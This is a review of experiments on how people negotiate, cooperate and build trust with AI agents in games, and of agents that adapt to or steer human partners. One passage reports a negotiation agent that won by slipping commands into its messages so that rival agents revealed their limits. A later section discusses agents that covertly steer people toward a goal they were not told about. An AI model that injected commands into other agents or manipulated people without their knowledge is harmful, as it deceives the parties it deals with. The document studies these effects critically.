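A study can show how people adapt to AI agents only if people negotiate with them, and in two larger studies they mostly don't. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had groups of people and groups of agents play the same trading game separately. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which agents negotiated with one another.

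| Study | Did people negotiate with AI? | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Bakhtin and colleagues | Yes, without being told | Scores of Cicero and people in the same games |
| Wongkamjan and colleagues | Yes, knowing a bot was present | Messages to and from Cicero and people |
| Gu and colleagues | Yes, some with Cicero's advice | Turns with and without advice |
| Fu and colleagues | Yes, knowingly | Human pairs and human–AI pairs |
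| Chen and Huang | Yes | Human–AI pairs and established results for human pairs |
| Qian and colleagues | No | Separate groups of people and of agents |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Only in a side study | Agents with different instructions |

In the trading game, three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player has private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. Players take turns proposing trades and earn whatever their chips gain in value. The 216 human participants played in 72 groups. The researchers then gave the same starting chips and values to groups of language models and to groups of agents programmed to infer other players' values from the trades those players accept.

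With three colours of chips, human groups achieved 59% of the largest possible gain, and the better language-model groups, which used GPT-4o, achieved 62%. People mostly proposed swapping equal numbers of chips, while the language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes at a loss to themselves. The others in their group usually accepted these offers.

An invented trade shows how such different habits can produce the same total. Suppose Ana values blue chips at 20 cents and Ben values them at 90:

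| Trade | Ana gains | Ben gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gives 5 blue for 5 green | $1.50 | $2.00 | $3.50 |
| Ana gives 5 blue for 3 green | $0.50 | $3.00 | $3.50 |

The total gain depends on where the blue chips end up, and the number of green chips determines who profits. If someone like Ben met a partner who habitually accepted three green chips, he might soon start asking to pay two. Qian and colleagues suggest that people could become more aggressive with agents like these, and that tough agents could gradually weaken people's habit of proposing fair trades. Their experiment could not test either idea because no group included both people and agents. The programmed agents were tough in that they asked for more chips than they gave. Their offers were often refused, but they still achieved the largest gains, up to 80% of the maximum. However, they were trading with copies of themselves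 that accepted any profitable offer, which people might not do.

In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, 253 people wrote instructions for agents based on GPT-4o-mini, which held about 120,000 negotiations. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but got less for themselves in the deals they made, while agents with more dominant instructions got more. The agent that claimed the most value used a tactic with no human equivalent, slipping commands into its messages that made opposing agents reveal their limits and then pressing them for better terms.

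In the side study, which was still collecting data, 259 people had held 1,550 negotiations with the competition's agents. People's ratings of how a negotiation felt were moderately correlated with the agents' ratings (r = 0.54), which Vaccaro and colleagues take as a sign that their findings carry over to people. The correlation is some evidence that people appreciate warmth from an agent, but it leaves about 70% of the variation in ratings unexplained, and the ratings don't measure whether people concede more to a warm agent.

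Two members of the team have since argued for using such data more cautiously. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) describe mixed evidence on whether people respond to an AI negotiator as they would to a human. They propose using many negotiations between agents to find which combinations of warmth and dominance are worth testing, and smaller samples with people to measure where human behaviour differs from the agents'.

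## Trust and the choice between human and AI partners

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided who played with whom. Outside the laboratory, people can often avoid an AI agent or pick a human instead, so their trust in the agent affects whether they work with it. Researchers measure trust in several ways, which often give conflicting results. They ask people how much they trust a partner, watch whether people take a risk that depends on the partner, or let people choose a partner.

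Each measure of trust also reflects something else. Questionnaire answers have no consequences for the person giving them and may reflect how much they enjoyed the game. In a trust game, a person may send a bot less money because nobody benefits from what it keeps, even if they expect a fair return. People may also choose a partner because the alternative is worse or because the partner is easy to exploit. Students who played the prisoner's dilemma with GPT-4 rated its helpful version as more trustworthy than other people, but cooperated with it less than with people. Dvorak and colleagues found that people trusted a partner less when ChatGPT made the partner's decisions, but often let ChatGPT make decisions for them.

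### What a questionnaire can capture

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* introduces two questionnaires, which the researchers tested on 409 people in three studies. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about how a partner behaved during a task, such as whether it made its aims clear. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about the team as a whole, the partner's contribution and the respondent's own contribution. People rate each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

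In one study, 182 people checked facts with chatbots, and in another, 133 electric-car drivers rated Tesla's trip planner. In the third, 94 students played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent that had practised only with the rule-based agent.

| Average rating | Person | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
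| Team as a whole | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

After the games but before the questionnaire, students learned whether each partner was human. That knowledge could explain the small difference between the person and the rule-based agent, but not the much larger difference between the two agents, because students knew both were artificial.

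Students rated their own contribution about the same whoever they played with. With the learned agent, students who thought it less competent tended to rate themselves higher (a correlation of −0.36). The researchers suspect that people like to see themselves as cooperative, but Hanabi also gives players few ways to be uncooperative.

In the chatbot and trip-planner studies, people who rated a system as cooperative also tended to rate it as trustworthy, with an average correlation of about 0.66. People answered both sets of questions in one sitting, which may have inflated the correlation. The researchers have not yet compared the ratings with game scores or error rates, so a high rating shows only that people felt they had a good partner.

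### Warmth, competence and the choice to play again

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, tested whether people's impressions of an agent predict their preferences better than their scores do. The 501 participants played Coins, in which two players of different colours move around a room collecting coins in either colour. Any coin earns the player who takes it 1 point, but taking one in the other player's colour costs that player 2. If half of the coins that each player takes are the wrong colour, the pair's average gain per coin is:

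$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 2) = 0$$

Agents trained to maximise only their own points ended up in this position, with a combined score near zero. Agents trained to value both players' points learned to leave the other player's coins alone. The researchers also made an erratic version of each agent, which moved at random half the time.

In the first two studies, 200 people played 12 one-minute games, rated each partner's warmth and competence, and compared partners after every two games. In the third, 301 people played once with one agent, then chose whether to play another round with it or alone. The table shows how well each type of information predicted these preferences, on a scale from 0 (no predictive value) to 1 (a perfect fit).

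| Information used for the prediction | Preference between two agents, first study | Choice to play again, third study |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents the person played with | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| The person's score | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Perceived warmth and competence | 0.44 | 0.24 |

Impressions predicted both better than scores did. In the third study, warmth accounted for most of that predictive power, and each one-unit rise in the warmth rating roughly doubled the odds of choosing to play with the agent again. Someone with a 50% chance of choosing the agent would have a 68% chance if they had rated it one unit warmer.

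Perceived competence had no detectable effect on that choice. In the first two studies, people even liked equally warm agents less the more competent they seemed. They also preferred the erratic selfish agent to the steady one. McKee and colleagues had not expected this, but it makes sense in a game where a skilful rival collects more of a person's coins.

The agents never spoke, so people could judge their warmth only from their moves, mainly whether the agents took the other player's coins. Perceived warmth may have reflected how the agent treated a person better than that person's score did, since the score also depends on the person's own skill and on where the coins appear. These results therefore don't mean that a friendly manner matters more than behaviour.

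People may also like a generous partner because they can take advantage of it. One participant described an agent as "easy to pick on, even though I wouldn't do that", and others took its coins and felt bad. McKee and colleagues think these reactions conflict with the claim that people are keen to exploit kind machines. But their study had no human partners for comparison, and participants might have felt even guiltier about exploiting a person, as the Americans in Karpus and colleagues' trust game did.

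### When people and bots compete to be chosen

In Coins, the alternative to playing with the agent was playing alone. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, had people and bots compete in a version of the trust game. Each round, a player called the selector has 10 points and meets two candidates. The selector asks both the same question, reads their replies, and either gives the points to one candidate or keeps them. Points given to a candidate triple to 30, and the candidate returns as many as it likes. The selector gains if the candidate returns more than 10.

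The 975 participants played in 90 groups, each with five selectors and ten candidates. In 75 of the groups, five of the candidates were GPT-4o bots. The researchers explained the rules to the bots but gave them no strategy. Selectors met a new pair of candidates every round, so they could learn how bots or people generally behaved but could not build a relationship with any one candidate.

In the first study's mixed groups, bots returned 19.1 points on average and people 11.4. Selectors who didn't know which candidates were bots still chose people slightly more often, in 45% of rounds compared with 41% for bots. They expected similar returns from both, about 13 points from people and 14 from bots. They could have done better by looking at reply length, since the longer reply came from a bot in 95% of rounds that included one.

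Jiang and colleagues explain this with a learning model in which people partly credit one type of candidate with the other's behaviour. In a simplified version, if a bot returns $R$ points, the selector's expectations of bots and humans change as follows:

$$B_{\text{bot}} \leftarrow B_{\text{bot}} + \alpha(R - B_{\text{bot}}) \qquad B_{\text{human}} \leftarrow B_{\text{human}} + \beta(R - B_{\text{human}})$$

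Here $\alpha$ is how much the selector learns about bots, and $\beta$ is how much they mistakenly learn about humans. Suppose the selector expects 12 points from either type and a bot returns 19. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.2, both expectations rise to 13.4. If the selector knows the partner was a bot, $\beta$ can fall to zero, and only the expectation of bots rises.

In the second study, half of the groups saw icons that identified the bots. This first hurt the bots and then helped them:

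| Groups that could see who was a bot | Chose a bot | Chose a person |
|---|---|---|
| First two rounds | 36% | 53% |
| Last five rounds | 54% | 39% |

Selectors could have chosen bots more often. Five of the ten candidates were bots, so about 78% of the possible pairs included at least one. A selector who always chose a bot when possible would therefore have chosen one in about 78% of rounds.

Selectors initially preferred people even though they did not expect more points from them. In the first two rounds, they expected 12.1 points from people and 13.7 from bots, although the difference was not statistically significant. By their own estimates, they gave up less than two points by choosing a person. They may have accepted this loss to avoid a machine, or to let another person keep the rest of the 30 points. As they learned how much more the bots returned, they expected to give up more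 by choosing a person.

In the third study, the game lasted 18 rounds. In the second half, selectors chose bots more often than people (50% of rounds versus 41%) even when they could not see who was a bot. As selectors in these groups chose people less often, they mostly kept their points instead. When selectors could see who was a bot, they switched from people to bots.

Human candidates did little to compete. In the second study, those whose identity was visible returned less as the game went on, and this made up for being chosen less often. Their earnings fell over 18 rounds. A person who returned more would have paid the full cost of improving selectors' opinion of people, but all human candidates would have shared the benefit.

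This recovery contrasts with the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, in which knowing that a partner was a bot reduced cooperation over 50 rounds. Different incentives in the two games could explain this. Someone who learns that a bot is cooperative may be tempted to exploit it in the prisoner's dilemma, but a selector cannot exploit a generous bot and can benefit from its generosity only by choosing it.

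### When an AI replaces a teammate

People also have to get used to AI partners that someone else chose for them. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2023) studied this with a cooking game from *Super Mario Party*, in which teams have one minute to collect the ingredients for a recipe. The game's built-in AI plays better than the vast majority of people.

According to Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board, Performance Drops* (2024), 110 two-person teams played 12 rounds. After six rounds, an AI replaced one member of some teams. Over the next six rounds, these teams gathered three fewer ingredients on average than teams that stayed together.

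The unchanged teams had already practised together for six rounds, so this gap includes the effect of losing a familiar teammate. Isolating the effect of the AI requires a comparison with teams that get a new human player.

Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* reports that players also coordinated less well, bumping into their teammates more often, and became less productive themselves. Scores fell in low- and medium-skill teams but not in high-skill ones, perhaps because skilled players had routines that a newcomer could fit into. Performance and coordination suffered most in the short term, which suggests that practice helped.

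Trust did not recover in the same way. People said in surveys that they distrusted the AI, and they distrusted it more after playing with it. They disliked working with it even when it outperformed human teammates and earned them a larger bonus. The AI's skill gave them no reason to trust it less, but a player who keeps colliding with a fast partner has good reason to think they can't rely on where it will go next.

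### Whether playing with machines changes how people treat each other

Experience with an agent can also affect how people treat the next human they meet. Harrell and Traeger tested this in two experiments with 4,171 people in total. Participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a program described as either a bot or a human, then ten more with a new partner, who was a real person.

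People who thought they had just played a bot cooperated less with the person they played next, even after the researchers accounted for how cooperative they had been in the first ten rounds. If someone had a 50% chance of cooperating after a partner they believed was human, their chance after a supposed bot would be about 32% in the first experiment and 43% in the second.

The first experiment probably overstates the drop in cooperation. People who had played a "bot" were more likely to suspect that their next partner was a machine. The researchers had also paired people who had faced the same kind of program, so two people who had become less cooperative could reinforce each other's behaviour. The second experiment paired people at random. The difference in suspicion disappeared, but a smaller drop in cooperation remained.

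The program's behaviour also affected how people then played with a new person, to a similar extent whether they had thought the program was a bot or a human. In the second experiment, people who had played a tit-for-tat program cooperated more at first than those whose partner had chosen at random, but this benefit faded by about the fifth round. People whose partner had always defected started normally but were cooperating less by the fourth round.

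The effects of the label and the program's behaviour can be combined, because Harrell and Traeger found no sign that one altered the other. The "bot" label multiplied the odds of cooperation by 0.74, and tit-for-tat multiplied them by 1.93 compared with random play:

$$0.74 \times 1.93 \approx 1.43$$

Someone who had just played a tit-for-tat "bot" would initially be more cooperative than someone who had played a "human" that chose at random. A bot that reciprocates can more than offset the effect of its label, at least for a few rounds.

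Reduced empathy may explain part of the label's effect. Before playing, people who expected a bot reported less empathy for their partner, and those with less empathy later cooperated less with the new person. Going from a bot to a person may also be a bigger change than going from one person to another, which could make people more cautious. Nobody started with the real person, so it is unclear whether the "bot" label made people less cooperative than usual or the "human" label made them more cooperative.

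Mutzner and colleagues found no such spillover among 236 people. After the public goods game described earlier, participants played one round of the prisoner's dilemma with a member of their group. Labelling the group's bot as AI rather than human made no detectable difference to how often they cooperated.

This is weak evidence against the earlier result. With a single decision from each person, a difference of less than about 13 percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance, and the effect in Harrell and Traeger's second experiment was probably smaller than that. The setting also differed, since most of the group was human and nobody could see what the bot had contributed. One partner in a mixed group may have less influence on a person than their only partner would have over ten rounds.

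Spillovers may extend beyond cooperation. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) reports two randomised experiments in which exposure to AI changed the language people shared with each other, what they paid attention to and how cohesive their team was.

### Whether trust follows reliability

Experience can correct people's expectations if they can see what an agent did and know that the agent did it. Without labels, selectors in Jiang and colleagues' first study underestimated the bots' returns by 5.4 points and overestimated people's by 1.4. Labels reduced the error for bots but did not eliminate it. In the cooking game, by contrast, two players produce one score. Collisions are easier to notice than the number of extra ingredients the AI collected, so people may learn more about its faults than its strengths.

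Trust can also grow faster than it should. Tan, Li and Wu (2025) found in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* that people in repeated trust games started out trusting AI and humans equally but gradually came to trust AI more. They also forgave an AI more readily than a human for failing to cooperate. Harrell and Traeger's participants were similarly patient with a "bot" that always defected. This tolerance helps a reliable agent recover from an occasional mistake, but it may also lead people to keep trusting an unreliable one for too long.

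Trust in a machine can also fall. In the long trust game by Liefooghe and colleagues, it fell faster than trust in a person.

Jiang and colleagues' bots were generous throughout, so selectors who overcame their initial reluctance to choose them always benefited. If the bots had returned less than people did, the same labels might have helped selectors learn to avoid them. But if people forgive machines more readily than they forgive other people, they could take longer to learn to avoid ungenerous bots than they took to learn to choose generous ones.

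## Agents that adapt to people and change how people play

What people learn about an agent stays true only while the agent keeps playing the same way. When the agent also adapts to the person, neither can treat the other's behavior as fixed. The person may come to expect a habit that the agent is about to drop, and the agent may adapt to something the person did only in response to the agent's own play.

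Two people who meet head-on in a corridor have this problem when both step aside in the same direction. Suppose a person switches sides with probability $p$ and an agent with probability $q$. They get past each other only if exactly one of them switches:

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

If the person switches 90% of the time and the agent never does, the two have a 90% chance of passing each other at each attempt. If the agent also switches 90% of the time, the chance falls to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. An agent that adapts therefore needs to predict, at least roughly, how the person will adapt to it.

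### A robot that decides whether to insist

In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) gave a robot a simple model of how people adapt. In their bounded-memory adaptation model, a person follows one of several plans and considers only the last few steps when deciding what to do next. If the robot is following a different plan, the person switches to it with probability α, which ranges from 0 for someone who never switches to 1 for someone who switches almost at once.

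In a simplified version, where each disagreement gives the person a fresh chance to switch, the probability of having switched after $n$ disagreements is:

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^n$$

With an α of 0.3, this comes to 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83% after five disagreements. So a robot that keeps insisting will eventually win over most people with this α, but the pair gets nothing done while they disagree.

The robot doesn't know a new partner's α and has to estimate it. Suppose it starts by treating five values as equally likely. Each time the person refuses to switch, it multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α, the chance of a refusal, and rescales the results to add up to 100%:

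| Refusals so far | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| One | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Two | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 0.17 |

Now suppose the robot's plan is worth 10 points, the person's plan is worth 6, and each wasted step costs 1. The robot gets 6 by yielding now. If it insists once more and then yields if it has to, it expects:

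$$10\alpha + (1-\alpha)(6-1) = 5 + 5\alpha$$

This is more than 6 if α is above 0.2. The robot should therefore keep insisting after one refusal and yield after two. Someone with an α of 0.3 has a 51% chance of switching by then, so the robot yields to about half of these people. The real robot made the same kind of trade-off, but planned over the whole task instead of one step ahead.

### The table-carrying experiment

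Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the model online with 69 people. Participants clicked buttons to help a robot called HERB carry a table out of a room, then watched videos of the result. The table turned only when the person and the robot chose the same direction. HERB could see the door better if it faced the door on the way out, but the table's starting position made facing the opposite way look quicker. The researchers kept only participants who at first preferred the option that looked quicker.

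| Robot | What it did | People who ended up using its plan |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Always insisted | All of them |
| Mutually adaptive | Insisted until it judged that the person would not switch | 57% |
| Cross-trained | Swapped roles with the person to learn their preference | 26% |

The two percentages work out to 13 of 23 people and 6 of 23, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.036). The cross-trained robot's job was to follow people's preferences, so its lower figure does not mean it failed at that job. People trusted the adaptive robot about as much as the cross-trained one and more than the fixed one, though the difference from the fixed one was only just significant (p = 0.048). *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports similar results from experiments on carrying objects, moving around people and sharing control of a robot. In these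 experiments, teams did better when both sides adapted than when only the robot did, and trust was about the same.

In an earlier pilot with 30 people, the robot assumed that people remembered only one step, and in 23% of cases the person and the robot kept swapping plans. When someone tried the robot's plan and then went back to their own, the robot had just switched to that person's plan, so it wrongly classed a stubborn person as willing to follow it. To avoid this, the researchers had the robot assume a three-step memory in the main experiment.

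### How a robot that yields can teach people to insist

The model treats α as a fixed trait, but people's willingness to switch may also depend on what the robot has done before. In a follow-up, the researchers reset the robot's estimate of α and had 43 people carry the table again. Those who had refused to switch the first time trusted the robot more after it gave way. The researchers had expected this trust to make them more willing to follow the robot, but only 13% of them switched the second time.

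In another experiment, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had insisted on their own way with the table, 79% did so again in the hallway. One explained that the robot would "eventually figure it out and move in the opposite direction". People who had followed the robot's plan with the table had never seen it give way, and half of them insisted on their own way in the hallway.

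Comments like this suggest that the robot was teaching stubborn people that stubbornness works. But people's own choices determined which of the two groups they were in, so these people may also have been more stubborn to begin with. To separate the explanations, researchers could randomly pair people with a robot that yields or one that doesn't, then give everyone the same new task.

People may also change their plans because they learn what the robot can do, which the model leaves out. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), people learn in this way instead of simply copying the robot's plan. It is therefore sometimes better for the robot to show the person its abilities, even if another action would bring a higher immediate reward. Teams did better with this robot than with one that expected people to adapt completely.

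### Learning to lead people from recordings

The table-carrying robot started with a list of plans, with the best one already identified. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) instead trained an Overcooked agent to find its own ways of influencing people, using only recordings of pairs of people playing.

Nobody in the recordings handed a partner a plate to get them to serve the soup. But sometimes a player who had picked up a plate by mistake put it down on a counter, and sometimes a player noticed a plate nearby and used it. An agent that only imitates people would copy each of these actions separately. Offline reinforcement learning can join them by estimating how much reward each action eventually leads to. In simplified form, the value of action $a$ in situation $s$ is:

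$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the situation that follows, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and serving a soup earns 40 points. If a player with a plate beside them usually serves a soup one step later, having the plate there is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36 points. Putting it there one step earlier is then worth 0.9 × 36 ≈ 32 points, even though no single recording shows the whole sequence. The method also lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the recordings, because there is little evidence about where those actions lead.

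The researchers recorded 20 ordinary games, plus five in which one player had a secret extra task of moving ingredients to the counters. They then changed the scoring so that soups counted double in one kitchen if the human served them, and in another if they contained only tomatoes. The agent trained for these bonuses, but its human partners did not know about them.

Ten people played about three rounds with each agent in each kitchen. Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game* reports that teams with the new agent averaged 220 points with the human-serving bonus, about 50% more than teams with the next-best agent, and 165 with the tomato bonus, about double the other teams' scores. The competing agents either imitated all the recordings, imitated only the best ones, or trained with Fictitious Co-Play. In one game, the new agent put a plate near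 its partner and went to fetch more ingredients, and the partner dropped an onion to plate the soup.

### Changing a partner's strategy

Getting someone to pick up one plate does not necessarily change what they do next. Hong and colleagues therefore trained another agent to infer its partner's current strategy from the partner's last few moves and update this guess during the round. In the recordings for this agent, one player knew about the tomato bonus and the other knew only that they were missing some information.

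The agent learned to stand between its partner and the onions until the partner went for tomatoes, and then return to its own work. With the same ten people, it scored roughly 50% more than the version that did not track its partner's strategy.

To check whether the new agent was simply better at cooking, the researchers also paired each agent with a program that always fetched onions. All the agents then scored about the same, so the new agent's advantage depended on having a partner who could change. This is good evidence that the new agent wasn't just doing more of the work. But the program, unlike people, never varied its play, so some of the agent's advantage with people could have come from adapting to them instead of changing how they played.

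Hong and colleagues also found that pairs earned more in the last 100 timesteps of a round than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence of influence, because the pots start empty, so even two players who never changed how they played would earn little at the beginning.

### Modelling a partner who is modelling the agent

A person who is trying to work out what the agent will do may hold back until it shows its hand. If the agent is also waiting to see what the person does, nothing happens. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, prepared an agent for such partners in three stages:

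1. They started with a set of robot players that each follow one fixed strategy.
2. They trained simulated humans with these robots. The simulated humans learned to wait, see which robot they had, and then adapt to it.
3. They froze the simulated humans and trained the final agent with them.

The final agent learned to commit to a recipe first because its partner was probably waiting to see which one it chose. The agent and its partners never learned at the same time, so they could not develop signals that only they understood.

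In a version of Overcooked where neither cook can succeed alone, the agent completed the task 90% of the time with eight partners it had not met before, compared with 57.5% for the next-best agent. The other agents often kept switching recipes at the same time as their partners, so the two remained mismatched.

All eight partners were simulated, and Biswas and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. Real people may not wait as the simulated partners did. If a person has learned from an earlier robot that standing firm works, they could end up in a stand-off with an agent that also commits first.

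### Learning what people expect of each other

An agent might need to adapt less to each person if it knew what people generally expect. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, looked for such expectations in a game where a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some by speeding up or slowing down. Whoever crosses first gains 50. In a collision, both players lose their points, and the penalty is 100 points for the vehicle's player and 150 for the pedestrian's.

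The researchers compared good and bad outcomes in 3,456 games between people, and found three things that went with success:

- **Predictability:** it became clear early on who would cross first.
- **Complementary aims:** one player claimed priority and the other gave way.
- **Respect for advantage:** the player who was closer or faster usually went first.

They measured unpredictability as the entropy of the three possible outcomes, with probabilities $p_i$ that a neural network estimated from both players' movements:

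$$h = -\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If "pedestrian first", "vehicle first" and "collision" are equally likely, $h$ is 1.58 bits. If their probabilities are 90%, 8% and 2%, it is 0.54 bits. In the best games $h$ fell quickly, while in games that ended in a collision it stayed high until late in the game.

Yang and colleagues wrote the three principles into instructions for the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Since the model was too slow to play live, they trained a small, fast network to copy its decisions. They also made three more versions with different instructions and had 24 new people play 72 games each against all four.

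When the agent was given the principles, it and its human partner together scored nearly four times as much as when it was given only a description of the game, and 43% more than pairs of people in the original experiment. The human partners averaged 68 points, compared with the 75 they would have received from an even split of the highest possible total. But the combined score was only 12% higher than when the model was simply told to put safety first. The comparison with human pairs is also loose, because those pairs were different people playing a longer session.

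Participants believed that some of their opponents were human, although all were agents. The results therefore show that people coordinate well with an agent that behaves as they expect another person to behave, but they don't show whether people expect the same of a machine. Some of the behavior people expect of each other may also be undesirable in a machine. The instructions encouraged the vehicle to be more assertive because it loses less in a collision, and people played that way, but a self-driving car that did the same would be taking advantage of the pedestrian's vulnerability.

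### People who change their play to train an AI

People can also try to shape the agent. In Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, 213 people decided whether to accept offers in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Each person saw 24 proposals for dividing $10, half from an AI and half from people. About half the participants read that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session.

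People who thought they were training an AI refused offers of $1 to $3 more often than the other participants (p = 0.01), but the two groups responded to offers of $4 to $6 in about the same way. Whether an offer came from a person or an AI made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, people also refused unfair offers more often when only others would meet the AI they trained, so they weren't just trying to get better offers for themselves.

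Refusing unfair offers cost people little in the first experiment. The researchers paid out one randomly chosen round at 5% of its value, so refusing $3 cost 15 cents if that round was chosen and nothing otherwise. People might do less to teach an AI to be fair if doing so cost them more.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended the work to five experiments, each with about 200 to 300 people according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People again refused unfair offers in order to train the AI, whether or not they could benefit. When they returned for another session and were told their choices would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one before kept behaving as if they still were. The researchers conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit.

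This makes it harder to infer people's preferences from their behavior. Suppose someone normally accepts an offer of $3 but refuses it when training an AI. A program that learns from the refusal and later bargains for her will turn down deals she would have taken. But if the program's job is to propose fair divisions, the refusal may be a better guide than her usual choice, because it shows how she thinks an AI should behave. Whether such training data is biased, as Treiman and colleagues describe it, therefore depends on how the program will use it.

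Asking people to stop teaching the AI may not solve the problem, since they can keep doing it out of habit after the training ends. A cleaner comparison requires people who never thought they were training an AI.

### An assistant that has to infer the goal

The Overcooked agent had information about a bonus that its partner did not have. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite situation in the building game Minecraft, where the person knows what they want to build and the assistant has to infer it from their actions. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, far too many to check one by one. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the person's next actions and the reward from different moves, and it plans ahead while the goal is still uncertain.

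In a study with people, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish their buildings. This is a reasonable measure of help because the person chose the goal. But people who realise that the assistant is learning from their moves may start placing blocks to show it what they want, as the ultimatum-game players did by refusing offers. An assistant that assumes every block is placed only to build could misinterpret those moves.

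### When steering a partner is help and when it is manipulation

Hong and colleagues argue for agents that influence people, because people often lack information or fall into poor habits, and an agent that has better information or a better strategy can coach them. Their agent and its partners earned more together than they would have if the agent had gone along with what people were doing. Emma Brunskill, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Science News Explores that such agents could help people reach their own goals when they don't know how best to do so.

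People also influence other players without asking permission, and this is a normal part of playing together. Some participants in The Mind paused between cards to slow down their artificial partner, and nobody would call this manipulation. In Diplomacy, players expect others to try to change their plans.

The objection to this influence is that people in the Overcooked experiment never agreed to it and could not judge it, because they didn't know what the agent was trying to achieve. The reward was "shared" only in that both players got the same score. A person who doesn't know that tomatoes count double has no reason of their own to avoid onions. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with the wrong goal, or a poor understanding of what people value, could use the same skills to make things worse. Their example is recommender systems that lead people to waste time on social media.

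How an agent steers people also matters. An agent that puts a plate on the counter gives the person another option, which they can ignore, while one that stands in front of the onions takes an option away. Micah Carroll, who led the original Overcooked study, told Science News Explores that blocking someone may be fine in a game but could be dangerous if an AI blocked access to places or information. He said people still lack good ways to tell an AI which kinds of influence they accept, such as arguing for a strategy but "not forcing me to do it if I don't want to".

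The table-carrying robot comes closer to this. Its disagreement was obvious, and it gave in if the person held out. People trusted it more than the robot that never gave in, which suggests that being able to refuse matters to them. But their trust doesn't show that the influence is acceptable, because people may also trust an agent whose influence they haven't noticed.

In the Overcooked experiment, the agent had to steer people only because nobody had told them about the bonus. Telling them that tomato soup counts double might have raised the score just as much and let them decide for themselves, but Hong and colleagues did not test this. If people who knew the rule did equally well, it would be hard to justify having the agent block their way. People who knew the rule but still went back to using onions might welcome a nudge, and the researchers could ask them beforehand whether they wanted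 one.

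## What game experiments can and cannot tell alignment research

Hong and colleagues' agent learned to steer ten people in a cooking game. Whether this result tells us anything about AI agents and the public depends on the experiment's internal and external validity. An experiment has internal validity if its design supports what the researchers conclude about their own participants, for instance that the agent caused them to change recipe. It has external validity if the result also holds for other people, agents and situations. Researchers can usually fix problems with internal validity by running a better experiment. External validity also depends on how closely agents used at work resemble those in a game, which researchers have to study outside the game.

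### Short sessions, frozen agents and missing human partners

The median participant in the Overcooked study by Zhang and colleagues spent 34 minutes on the whole experiment, including a tutorial and a questionnaire after each of six rounds. If the game ran at its original speed, people played with each agent for half a minute.

A longer experiment can reverse the result of a shorter one. When Jiang and colleagues labelled the bots in their trust game, people chose bots less often than humans in the first two rounds but more often in the last five.

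A better design would bring the same people back to the same agent over days or weeks. DeepMind gave its two professional testers 12 hours against the Capture the Flag agents, but two people can't represent users in general. Treiman and colleagues brought larger groups back for a second session, but to test whether a habit had lasted, not to study how people get to know an agent.

Zhang and colleagues finished training their agents before anyone played. For each method, they trained eight agents from different random starting points and randomly chose one for each participant, so that the comparison would not depend on one lucky agent. Freezing an agent helps because any lasting change must then come from the person, but it leaves out what happens when both sides learn. Researchers can measure that by randomly assigning people either an agent that learns or a frozen copy of it. The experiment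 with The Mind came close to this design, since each timing strategy had one version that adjusted its tempo to the person and one that did not.

After every round, Zhang and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent's actions were "human-like", although all six partners were agents. Researchers can use the answers to rank the agents, but not to measure how far the best one is from a real person. A study can fix this by including a human partner, as the CoMeDi study did with an expert player.

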